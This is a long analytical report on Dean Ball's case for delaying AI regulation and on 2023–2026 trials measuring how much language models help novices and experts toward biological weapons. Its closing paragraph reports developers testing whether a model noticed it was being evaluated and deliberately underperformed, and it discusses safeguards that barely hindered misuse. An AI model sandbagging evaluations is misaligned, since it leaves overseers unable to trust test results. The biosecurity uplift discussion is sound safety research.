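Ball thought superintelligence very likely within twenty years, but he doubted it would be all-powerful. Solving many problems requires access to the physical world, and organisations replace their equipment slowly. The United States has nuclear submarines that will stay in service until the 2050s, and Ball thought connecting all the military's hardware to a common system could take 15 to 20 years or more.

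He also expected AI to do more and more AI research, but with less dramatic results than some people fear. He thought companies would be short of computing power for at least five years, researchers had already found many of the easy improvements, and no model was close to spending months on a big idea of its own. He was much less certain about what would happen once machines did all the research. That may happen soon. In June 2026 The Cognitive Revolution noted that OpenAI's public timeline called for an AI research intern that September and a fully autonomous researcher in March 2028.

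Ball thought an AI was unlikely to turn on humanity of its own accord. He worried more about power, saying that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". He could also imagine GDP soaring while most people had little paid work left beyond caring for one another. He favored delay because he expected changes so large that a badly chosen rule could do lasting harm, not because he was optimistic.

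### Rules for a technology nobody has seen

Some of the unknowns Ball sees are economic. AI companies might end up selling much the same product, like electricity utilities, or one of them might dominate the market, as Standard Oil did. Governments have usually controlled utilities' prices, but the United States broke up Standard Oil, so a law designed for one outcome could suit the other badly.

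Ball's main technical example is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. A person who had never seen a particular construction machine could climb into the cab, recognise the brake and the steering wheel, and work out the rest by trial and error. Ball was confident that GPT-5 Pro, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, could not do the same with a machine absent from its training data without a lot of extra software.

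Developers might solve the problem by giving a model a very long memory, with a context window (the amount of material it can consider at once) of perhaps 50 million tokens, or words and parts of words. This would take enormous computing power, but the model's parameters would stay as they were when the developer tested it. Alternatively, someone might discover an algorithm that lets a model change its own parameters as it works. Ball said that governing a model with a long memory would be "not that different" from governing today's models, while a model that changed its own parameters would bring entirely different risks.

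He did not spell out the rules, but the two designs would need different ones. If the parameters stay fixed, a test before release still describes the model fairly well, and a company can erase a memory that causes trouble. If the model rewrites itself, the test describes only its starting point. Two hospitals that bought the same model in January might have quite different ones by June, and one might have lost its safeguards. A sensible law would then require repeated tests, and perhaps a way to restore an earlier version. Even a model with fixed parameters may do things that no test covered when it is given 50 million tokens of new material. Still, a legislature that wrote detailed testing rules in 2025 would have had to guess which design companies would use.

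The example gives much less reason to delay rules that would be useful with either design, such as protection for whistleblowers. Ball agreed, and listed several measures he thought would help in many possible futures, including publishing how a company intends its models to behave, watching for misuse as it happens, and checking the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

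Ball's other evidence about foresight was the recent death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself after hundreds of exchanges with ChatGPT about suicide. Ball pointed out that children's safety appeared nowhere in the EU's AI Act, SB 1047, Biden's executive order or his own Action Plan. That is slightly too strong, because the EU's Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their age. But people who had spent years predicting the harms of AI had largely missed one that soon reached the courts. Ball didn't blame anyone for failing to predict it, but he did blame people who turn bad predictions into laws that everyone else has to live with.

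He thought liability had worked better. OpenAI faced a lawsuit and announced parental controls without waiting for a new statute. But the company acted only after a boy had died. The case supports keeping liability alongside any advance rules, because no list of dangers will be complete, but it doesn't show that the dangers already listed were the wrong ones.

### How a rule could bring about what it was meant to prevent

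Ball's argument about path dependency starts with open-weight models. He entered AI policy partly to defend them, because he thought spreading the technology widely would limit the power of a few companies. If a government bans the release of the most capable open models to prevent misuse, investors stop funding them, customers build their businesses around closed models, and the few companies that sell closed models become richer. If the government later decides that concentrated power was the greater danger, it can repeal the ban, but the competitors no longer exist. Ball feared that through such a ban society would, "in a Shakespearean fashion, bring about the world that we do not want". He also admitted that open models might turn out to be terrible, which was part of his reason for not deciding yet.

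His examples of badly fitting laws were the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law modelled on parts of it. He described the Act as 110 pages telling companies to do a good job with AI, written by people who could not say what a good job was. Colorado kept having to delay its law. These examples support his claim that early rules fit badly, but they are weaker evidence that such rules are hard to undo, since both governments postponed the parts that were not working.

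Wiblin had three replies. If governments wait until a danger is visible, they may not have time to build the rules and institutions to deal with it. If they start early, they can practise, much as a technology company releases a product, sees how people react and improves it. And AI will keep changing, so the situation may never become clear. He also conceded that governments tend to pass rules and then neglect them.

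Ball answered mainly with a view of democracy, in which citizens are supposed to react to events and governments to citizens. He thinks people should not want the American government to be much more proactive than it is. This explains why governments usually act late, but not why acting late would be safe. On clarity, the continual learning example gives him a partial answer, because people will know within some years which design won. A government waiting for the answer to a particular question can tell when to stop waiting, but if it is waiting for AI as a whole to settle down, it could, on Ball's own timeline, still be waiting when superintelligence arrives.

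Ball's worry about power is also a reason to act sooner. A company worth $50 trillion would have far more money to fight a law than it has today, and far more customers who depend on its products. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because the companies could become entrenched while legislators wait to avoid locking in a bad law.

### Who would take over a regulator

Ball called a permanent government body overseeing the AI companies "a very dangerous thing". He thought people whose jobs AI threatens would try to use any such body for their own purposes, as he had said of teachers' unions, and that frontier safety would suffer.

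Ball thought this kind of politics had already begun. Nevada and Illinois had passed laws barring chatbots from providing mental health services, which he attributed to interest groups. Older workplace rules require a person to inspect construction sites even where a drone could do it. Ball accepted that society might want to reserve some jobs for people, but he wanted it to decide this deliberately. He supported federal preemption much more because of laws like these than because of SB 53.

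The two state laws don't support Ball's conclusion well. Legislators passed them without any AI regulator to take over, so refusing to create one would not have prevented the laws. The legislators' motives are also less obvious than Ball suggested. After the Raine case, a legislator could want to keep chatbots away from people in distress without caring about therapists' incomes.

Ball favoured private supervision instead. He worked with Fathom, a nonprofit that develops the idea of independent verification organisations. The government would charter several private bodies to examine AI companies, and would occasionally audit those bodies. Ball wanted them to use a tool from bank supervision called a "matter requiring attention", in which an examiner tells a bank that a practice breaks no rule but could become a serious problem, then returns in, say, six months to see what has changed. Such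 warnings suit a technology whose dangers are hard to list in advance.

Ball said he was only about 65 to 70 percent happy with the theory behind this. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) questions whether the private bodies would be independent. It also criticizes the debate for treating AI as one thing to govern, when it consists of several layers that call for different measures. The doubt about independence is serious because examiners have a reason to be lenient if AI companies can choose among them. Private supervision might prevent teachers' unions from influencing oversight but still allow AI companies to do so.

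### How sure a government should be

Ball also expects AI to change government. The early federal government had about 1,000 employees, and he hopes machines will one day do most of the state's technical work, leaving a small number of people to make the political decisions. He asked why anyone would stretch ageing institutions to cover AGI when much better ones might soon be possible. But this argument applies to every law on every subject, and the present institutions will have to deal with whatever happens before better ones arrive.

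Ball requires more confidence for laws than for his own decisions. He would bet on his view of the future in financial markets, but at 60 or 70 percent confidence he would not impose it on millions of people. He said he would hold back even as emperor of the world, because he distrusts his own intuitions. Wiblin compared this to a doctor who recommends one thing to patients but would do another in their place. A patient usually wants the doctor's best guess, including the parts that would be hard to defend. Wiblin asked whether Ball was worried about being wrong or about imposing his views on others, and Ball said both.

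The earlier worked example can test the worry about being wrong. Suppose a rule fits the danger only if its author's picture of the future is right, and the legislature never repairs a bad rule. If the harm has a one-in-ten chance of arriving before a waiting government acts, the author should be at least 92.5 percent sure of that picture before acting now. If the chance is one in two, 62.5 percent is enough. Ball's standard is therefore sensible for dangers that are likely to give plenty of warning, but too strict for those that may not. The calculation doesn't address his objection to imposing a guess on other people, which is a matter of political principle.

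### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball had published his alternative to compute thresholds that July, with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not particular models. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House.

They accept that laws often use rough proxies, but argue that training compute is a poor one and getting worse. No research shows that models become especially likely to cause a catastrophe at 10^26 operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, even though its training compute was almost certainly below that threshold.

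Counting the operations is also becoming harder. Developers now use models to generate training data, and legislators would have to decide whether that computation counts. They would also need a rule for training runs that fail and start again. If a model keeps learning after release, all its later use might count as training. And if a model trained with a lot of computation discovers a design that lets its successor be trained with much less, the more capable successor could fall under the limit. Legislators could answer each of these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their work to stay just under the limit.

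A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this for now because companies would be better off not testing for such abilities if finding one brought them under the law. Much of what the public knows about the dangers comes from developers' own tests.

The paper's sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. Large companies already track research spending because it is tax-deductible, and Ball told 80,000 Hours that this gives them more reason to overstate it than to hide it. The paper compares AI companies to banks, whose products can turn dangerous overnight if the bank starts managing itself badly. Regulators therefore supervise the whole bank, whereas they can approve a drug once because it does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

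Supervising the firm also catches dangers that no single model presents. A company might let someone steal the secret of a powerful new training method, or hire a saboteur. It might also have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous information about biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could pose a serious biological weapons risk.

The paper leaves open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. For disclosure, it suggests that companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities, and also before any decision likely to increase the danger substantially. That would avoid arguments over whether an updated model counts as a new one.

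Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. A company might split itself up so that no part spends $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one. The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would leave most of the problem unaddressed. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. Strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they recommend investing heavily in making society harder to attack.

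SB 53 falls between the two approaches because it combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The paper had called such a mixed design a sensible intermediate step.

Entity-based regulation also weakens Ball's case for waiting, because a company that spends $1 billion a year would be covered whether its models had long memories or rewrote themselves. Suppose the two designs are equally likely, and a rule written for one has a 90 percent chance of fitting if developers adopt that design and a 10 percent chance if they adopt the other, for an overall chance of 50 percent. Suppose a rule for companies has a 75 percent chance with either design. With the other figures from the worked example and no chance of repair, acting now with the narrow rule beats waiting only if the chance of the harm coming first is above 67 percent. With the broader rule, the threshold falls to 33 percent.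 These figures are invented, and a legislature would still have to decide what to require of the companies, which is harder than deciding which ones to cover.

### Problems that are already well defined

Ball's clearest example of a threat that justifies early action was that quantum computers could break encryption. Nobody has built one large enough to do this, but mathematicians have developed post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for such methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Apple already uses post-quantum cryptography in iMessage.

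A little over a year after the interview, the example was no longer just hypothetical. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the flaws, which are in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to adopt those standards several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft had backed the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible.

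Governments had prepared for quantum computers with new standards, which turned out to protect against AI as well because they strengthen the target, whoever attacks it. This was partly luck, since the models might have found a flaw in the new methods instead. The standards also protect only those who use them. They had existed for two years, but even two leading AI companies had been planning to take several more years to adopt them.

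Post-quantum cryptography is a defence, however, and nobody had to restrict quantum computers by law or decide which ones were dangerous. The case therefore supports early investment in defences more directly than it supports early rules for AI developers. It also gives some support to testing before release, because that is how the companies found the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI said they test models for this ability partly to give defenders time to act. They chose to run the tests and to tell the government promptly, but a less careful developer might do neither.

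### Similar advice from people who expect slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that nobody can usefully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, also oppose drastic early rules, but they start from a very different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both changed society profoundly. They reject treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. They mean "normal" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation about how to treat it.

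*AI as Normal Technology* forecasts gradual effects over decades, with existing institutions strong enough to keep people in control, according to a course guide from Aalborg University. In a critical review, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens writes that the paper recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a central goal and rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. The paper warns that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal.

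| | Ball | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 80 to 90 percent likely within twenty years | The wrong way to think about AI |
| Why heavy rules now would be a mistake | AI will change so much that they may not fit | Change will be slow enough for existing institutions to adapt |
| What to do meanwhile | Disclosure, private supervision, defences against known threats | Research to reduce uncertainty, and resilience |
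| What would most damage the argument | A danger that arrives before governments can react | Large effects within a few years |

Ball and the two Princeton researchers recommend similar policies despite their opposite forecasts, which makes the policies seem less likely to depend on either forecast. But all three share an important assumption, that AI will spread slowly through the physical economy, and they could all be wrong. Even if they are right, some harms don't depend on how fast AI spreads, because a person can misuse a model to make a weapon before hospitals and factories adopt AI.

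The critic's version on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may have reached the right policies for the wrong reason. If AI is more transformative than they think, it becomes more important for Western countries not to slow their defences while adversaries improve their attacks. This argument is closer to Ball's position than to Narayanan and Kapoor's, although it is more about rivals than about uncertainty.

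Their argument is also narrower than the title may suggest. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend one another's work, notes that the argument does not apply to laws against harms AI is already causing, such as deepfakes. Treating AI as a normal technology is compatible with regulating it, since electricity is a normal technology and has many safety rules.

### Ball's views since the interview

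*OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it hired Ball in June 2026. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he needed to be inside a leading AI company to think clearly about such companies as new centres of power, and that he would remain free to write publicly. His new job is a reason to read his later opinions more carefully.

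He still makes a recognisable version of his 2025 argument, but he has become more interested in what happens before a model is released. By May 2026 he and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier had proposed that companies voluntarily let the government try out frontier models before release. In an interview with Lawfare that month, he discussed whether compulsory licensing of frontier AI was inevitable. He also praised the disclosure laws in California and New York and a similar measure in Illinois, and saw the states as useful places to experiment. By then, his fear of a powerful regulator had become a fear that the federal government would monopolise frontier AI and make decisions about it in secret.

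He was also more open to slowing AI development. In 2025 he had said that it never occurred to him to want to shut it down. By June 2026 he was intrigued by the idea that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, could promise not to treat companies as a cartel if they made a narrow agreement to slow down. He still expected self-improving AI to produce steady progress rather than a sudden jump, but he thought it called for caution.

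In October 2026 The Harvard Crimson, in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reported on a lecture in which Ball urged people to reject the AI industry's assumption that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society. A year earlier, he had told Wiblin that such changes might be beyond anyone's control, though he did not like to think so.

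Ball now expects AI companies to make the most consequential decisions about AI before any public release, when rules triggered by a release don't yet apply. Of the changes in his views, this one matters most for the timing of regulation. In 2025 he wanted governments to wait until they could see the problem. If companies use their most capable systems privately for months first, the public will see the problem later than the companies do, and a government that waits for public evidence will have less time to act than he had assumed. SB 53's requirement for confidential summaries of risks from internal use is one of the few American rules that could shorten this delay.

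## 2023 to 2026: what tests show about AI help with biological weapons

Dean Ball wanted clearer evidence that models could cause a catastrophe before legislators took large steps against them. Researchers have been collecting such evidence on biological weapons since 2023. They measure substitutes for a real attempt, such as exam answers, written plans and harmless laboratory work. The results conflict, and much of the dispute is about which substitute is closest to a real attempt.

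### Early trials

In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The students collected a worrying amount of relevant information. But no comparison group used a search engine instead, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added.

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI made the comparison missing from earlier tests, between people using a language model and the web and people using the web alone. RAND had teams plan an attack on paper. OpenAI gave written tasks to biologists and students and let some of them use GPT-4. OpenAI's participants scored slightly higher with the model, but neither study found a statistically significant improvement.

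Other early trials were also small. The table shows RAND's study and three others from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Trial | Participants | Type of trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning exercise, web with or without AI | No significant uplift (p = 0.64) |
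| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Controlled trial with three groups | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Controlled laboratory trial | No evidence of uplift |
| A laboratory pilot, 2025 | 10 people, five in each group | Randomized laboratory trial | The AI group did somewhat better, but the trial was too small to be sure |

RAND's p-value means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 64 percent of the time. This result is no evidence of uplift, but it is also weak evidence against it. With 15 teams or eight people, only a very large effect would stand out from the ordinary differences between participants. The 2024 trials also tested models that developers have long since replaced.

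### 2025: expert scores and precautionary safeguards

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), introduced in 2025, asks about practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory, such as why an experiment has failed. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. Many questions include images. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model answering must select all the correct ones, so guessing rarely works.

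Virologists who could use the internet but not AI scored only about 22 percent on the test. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the best reasoning model of the time outscored 94 percent of them, even on questions from their own sub-fields. People used to get this kind of knowledge from experienced colleagues, so the result was more worrying than a high score on a textbook exam.

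In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had run a trial in which participants worked on a written task about acquiring biological weapons. Participants who used Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, and those who used a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies, apparently including Anthropic's, had samples as small as eight to ten people. The *System card* for the two models also covers tests by outside experts and several sets of written questions.

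Anthropic called its decision precautionary. It had not shown that Opus 4 would enable an attack, but it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated a new product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework, which activated extra safeguards. OpenAI said in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

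Both companies acted without proof because the tests are much better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer basic virology questions will not be much help to an attacker, but one that answers them well may or may not help much, because the attacker still has to make the weapon.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company sees a 20 percent chance that its new model could really help a novice make a biological weapon. Every model that could do this would pass a certain written test, and so would half of those that could not. If the new model fails, the company can rule out this danger. If it passes, the chance rises only from 20 to 33 percent. That is far from proof, but the company might reasonably decide that a one-in-three chance that its model could help someone build a biological weapon justifies some inconvenience to its customers.

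The 2025 classifications are therefore evidence that two developers had lost their main reason to feel reassured. People sometimes cite the classifications as findings that the models could help make weapons, but neither company claimed that.

### Novices in a laboratory

Better evidence required people to do physical work. When Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it was still largely unknown whether a model that scored high on written tests could help someone in a laboratory. Later that month, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial on this question. In it, 153 people spent eight weeks of the summer of 2025 in a laboratory run for the study by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

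About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

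Participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. AI therefore did not measurably improve completion of the three tasks, even though the models had scored well on biology tests.

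Too few people finished for the trial to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, while the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had expected 12 and 27 percent. At the low rate that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

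The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, and the difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the four main tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

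Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance. The trial does not show that the models were useless, but it makes a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, at least for beginners under these conditions.

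Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A technique is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph, and a beginner may not know which detail to ask a chatbot about.

Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. Other features may have hidden some of the benefit of AI. Participants could not use AI to obtain supplies or set up a laboratory, and they could not study between sessions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and was represented on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.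 The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance, which would have made it hard to choose a convenient one later.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, published a study in the same month with a much more alarming result. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with or without access to several AI models. Participants with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

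The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is larger than the proportional increase in accuracy. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent. This is a large improvement, but most answers were still wrong with AI. The gain varied a lot between tests.

| Test | Average score with the internet only | Average score with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
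| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% |
| A biology design task that required programming | 17% | 78% |
| A long virology design problem | 58% | 53% |

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is a similar exam about laboratory work with pathogens that concern biosecurity experts. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on both this test, where the experts averaged 31 percent, and the VCT, where they averaged 22 percent. On a test of general molecular biology, the novices scored lower than the experts, 25 percent to 33 percent.

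The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Only ten of the 57 participants took the written tests. These ten had no scientific background and answered the questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 did the programming and design tasks, usually one each. Ten people are too few to represent the public or the kinds of people who might misuse a model, even if they answer many questions.

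The long virology problem was the only one of the eight tests on which AI brought no improvement. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage, since nobody had to search for the paper. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the paper, AI helps novices largely by finding and assembling scattered information, and it helps less when they already have the right document.

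Novices using AI also often did worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, for example, an AI model alone scored 49 percent, nearly twice as much as the people using AI. About half of the participants said they were unsure which answer to trust when models disagreed, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The same model could therefore provide more uplift as people get used to relying on AI.

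Nearly 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the safeguards barely hindered misuse. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because several of the exams avoid openly dangerous questions, and a safeguard that lets a student ask about a failed experiment may be working as intended. The finding also applies to safeguards as they were in mid-2025. Still, it is a reason not to assume that ordinary refusals will stop people from learning techniques with both harmless and harmful uses.

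In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute had reported a similar advantage in written work. Novices with AI were much more likely than those with only the internet to write workable laboratory plans for recovering a virus. A workable plan is closer to a real capability than a correct exam answer, but it may still not be enough, since many of Hong and colleagues' participants worked for eight weeks and never completed all the steps.

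### Why written and laboratory results disagree

The obvious explanation for the gap is that novices lack hands-on skill. Scientists use the term tacit knowledge for abilities that are hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are unwell. If a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back, a better chatbot will make little difference until it can also teach those abilities.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that this was only a partial explanation. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the AI group in Active Site's trial. They looked at the task of assembling pieces of DNA, where participants had to choose the right pieces at a computer before starting lab work.

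The original analysis counted 56 participants as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among those they had asked for. Only 12 of them succeeded, or 21 percent, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41 percent of that group, and 27 of the 44 failures that had seemed to happen in the laboratory began with bad decisions made at a computer.

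The mistakes often came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 frequently gave wrong advice, especially when a novice asked a vague question, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of these errors. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, but the 41 percent may overestimate how well novices in general would do in the lab, because those who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Nobody has yet shown that better advice would have helped the others finish.

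The people at SecureBio also think others exaggerate the tacit knowledge barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) separate basic laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that someone can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 biological sciences degrees in 2022, and that even high school students learn basic laboratory work quickly.

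Active Site's results support both halves of this distinction. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher, so the need for basic skills is probably a weaker protection than many people assume. But hardly anyone in either group had completed the whole sequence after eight weeks of practice. The trial did not test Jia and colleagues' claim that some dangerous work needs only basic skills, so they may still be right.

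Automation could eventually make some manual skill unnecessary. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which can write and run programs as well as answer questions, on tasks that combine biology and software. The leading agents matched or exceeded human experts, though the comparison group was too small for the exact rankings to be reliable. A model also wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then successfully joined pieces of DNA. This was a single routine step on expensive equipment that few novices own, but it shows that automation can lower the barrier of hands-on skill, especially for people who already have access to a well-equipped laboratory.

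The written tests become less informative as they saturate, meaning that the best models score too high for the tests to separate them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis of eight developers, found that all the publicly described biology tests had saturated rapidly, including some designed to capture practical laboratory skills. By 2026, a pre-release version of one model had outscored every expert in SecureBio's comparison.

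In the earlier invented example, half of the harmless models passed the written test, and a pass raised the estimated chance that a model was dangerous from 20 to 33 percent. If all harmless models pass, that chance stays at 20 percent after a pass, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from a perfect score by next year's model. Developers could write harder exams, but Epoch AI notes that such tests nearly always miss many complications of real work.

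Laboratory trials are slow. Active Site's participants worked between June and August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. The trial's main models were already out of date by then, and by December 2026 several newer generations had replaced them. Written tests take days to run, so developers can report them for each new model. The latest exam scores and the latest laboratory results therefore usually come from different models, and part of the apparent gap between them exists because the exams tested newer ones.

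How much AI helps also depends on the user. Experts write most exam questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem, describe it and recognise a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

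It is plausible that AI helps people with more biology experience more, but this has not yet been well tested. Hong and colleagues found no sign of it, but they looked only at the cell culture task and had excluded anyone with real laboratory training. Nobody has run a trial of similar size with biology graduates. This matters because a graduate who wants to cause harm has already overcome much of what stopped Active Site's beginners.

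### The newest models

In their own assessments, developers now look more often at how much models help trained people. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or use known weapons, and Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached it. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. The 2025 precaution is now routine, and the company now focuses mainly on experts rather than novices.

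Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

The system card for Mythos 5.2 (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) describes an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research scenarios, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for reports teams had produced with Claude Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished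 within the allotted 16 hours without the model.

However, no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it cited papers of little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

The exercise suggests that AI saves experts a great deal of time but does not yet give them good plans they would otherwise have lacked. However, the 15 days are a grader's estimate and the claims about finishing in 16 hours are participants' opinions, which are less reliable than a comparison with teams who worked without the model. People who have just relied on a tool for two days may find it hard to judge how they would have done without it.

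Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of such documents, agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. A threshold gives little protection if the company that set it does not say which result would cross it. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a truly dangerous model in advance, because each new model looks like a modest improvement on the last. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's judgement on the previous model, Mythos 5.1, asked for new tests designed with third parties, larger trials with people, and independent assessments. It noted that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026.

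Other developers face the same difficulty. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse using threat scenarios, fixed sets of questions and testing by outsiders. It also examines whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately performed badly. This was hardly a concern with the chatbots of 2023. It threatens the one thing written tests did well, because a failed test is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability.

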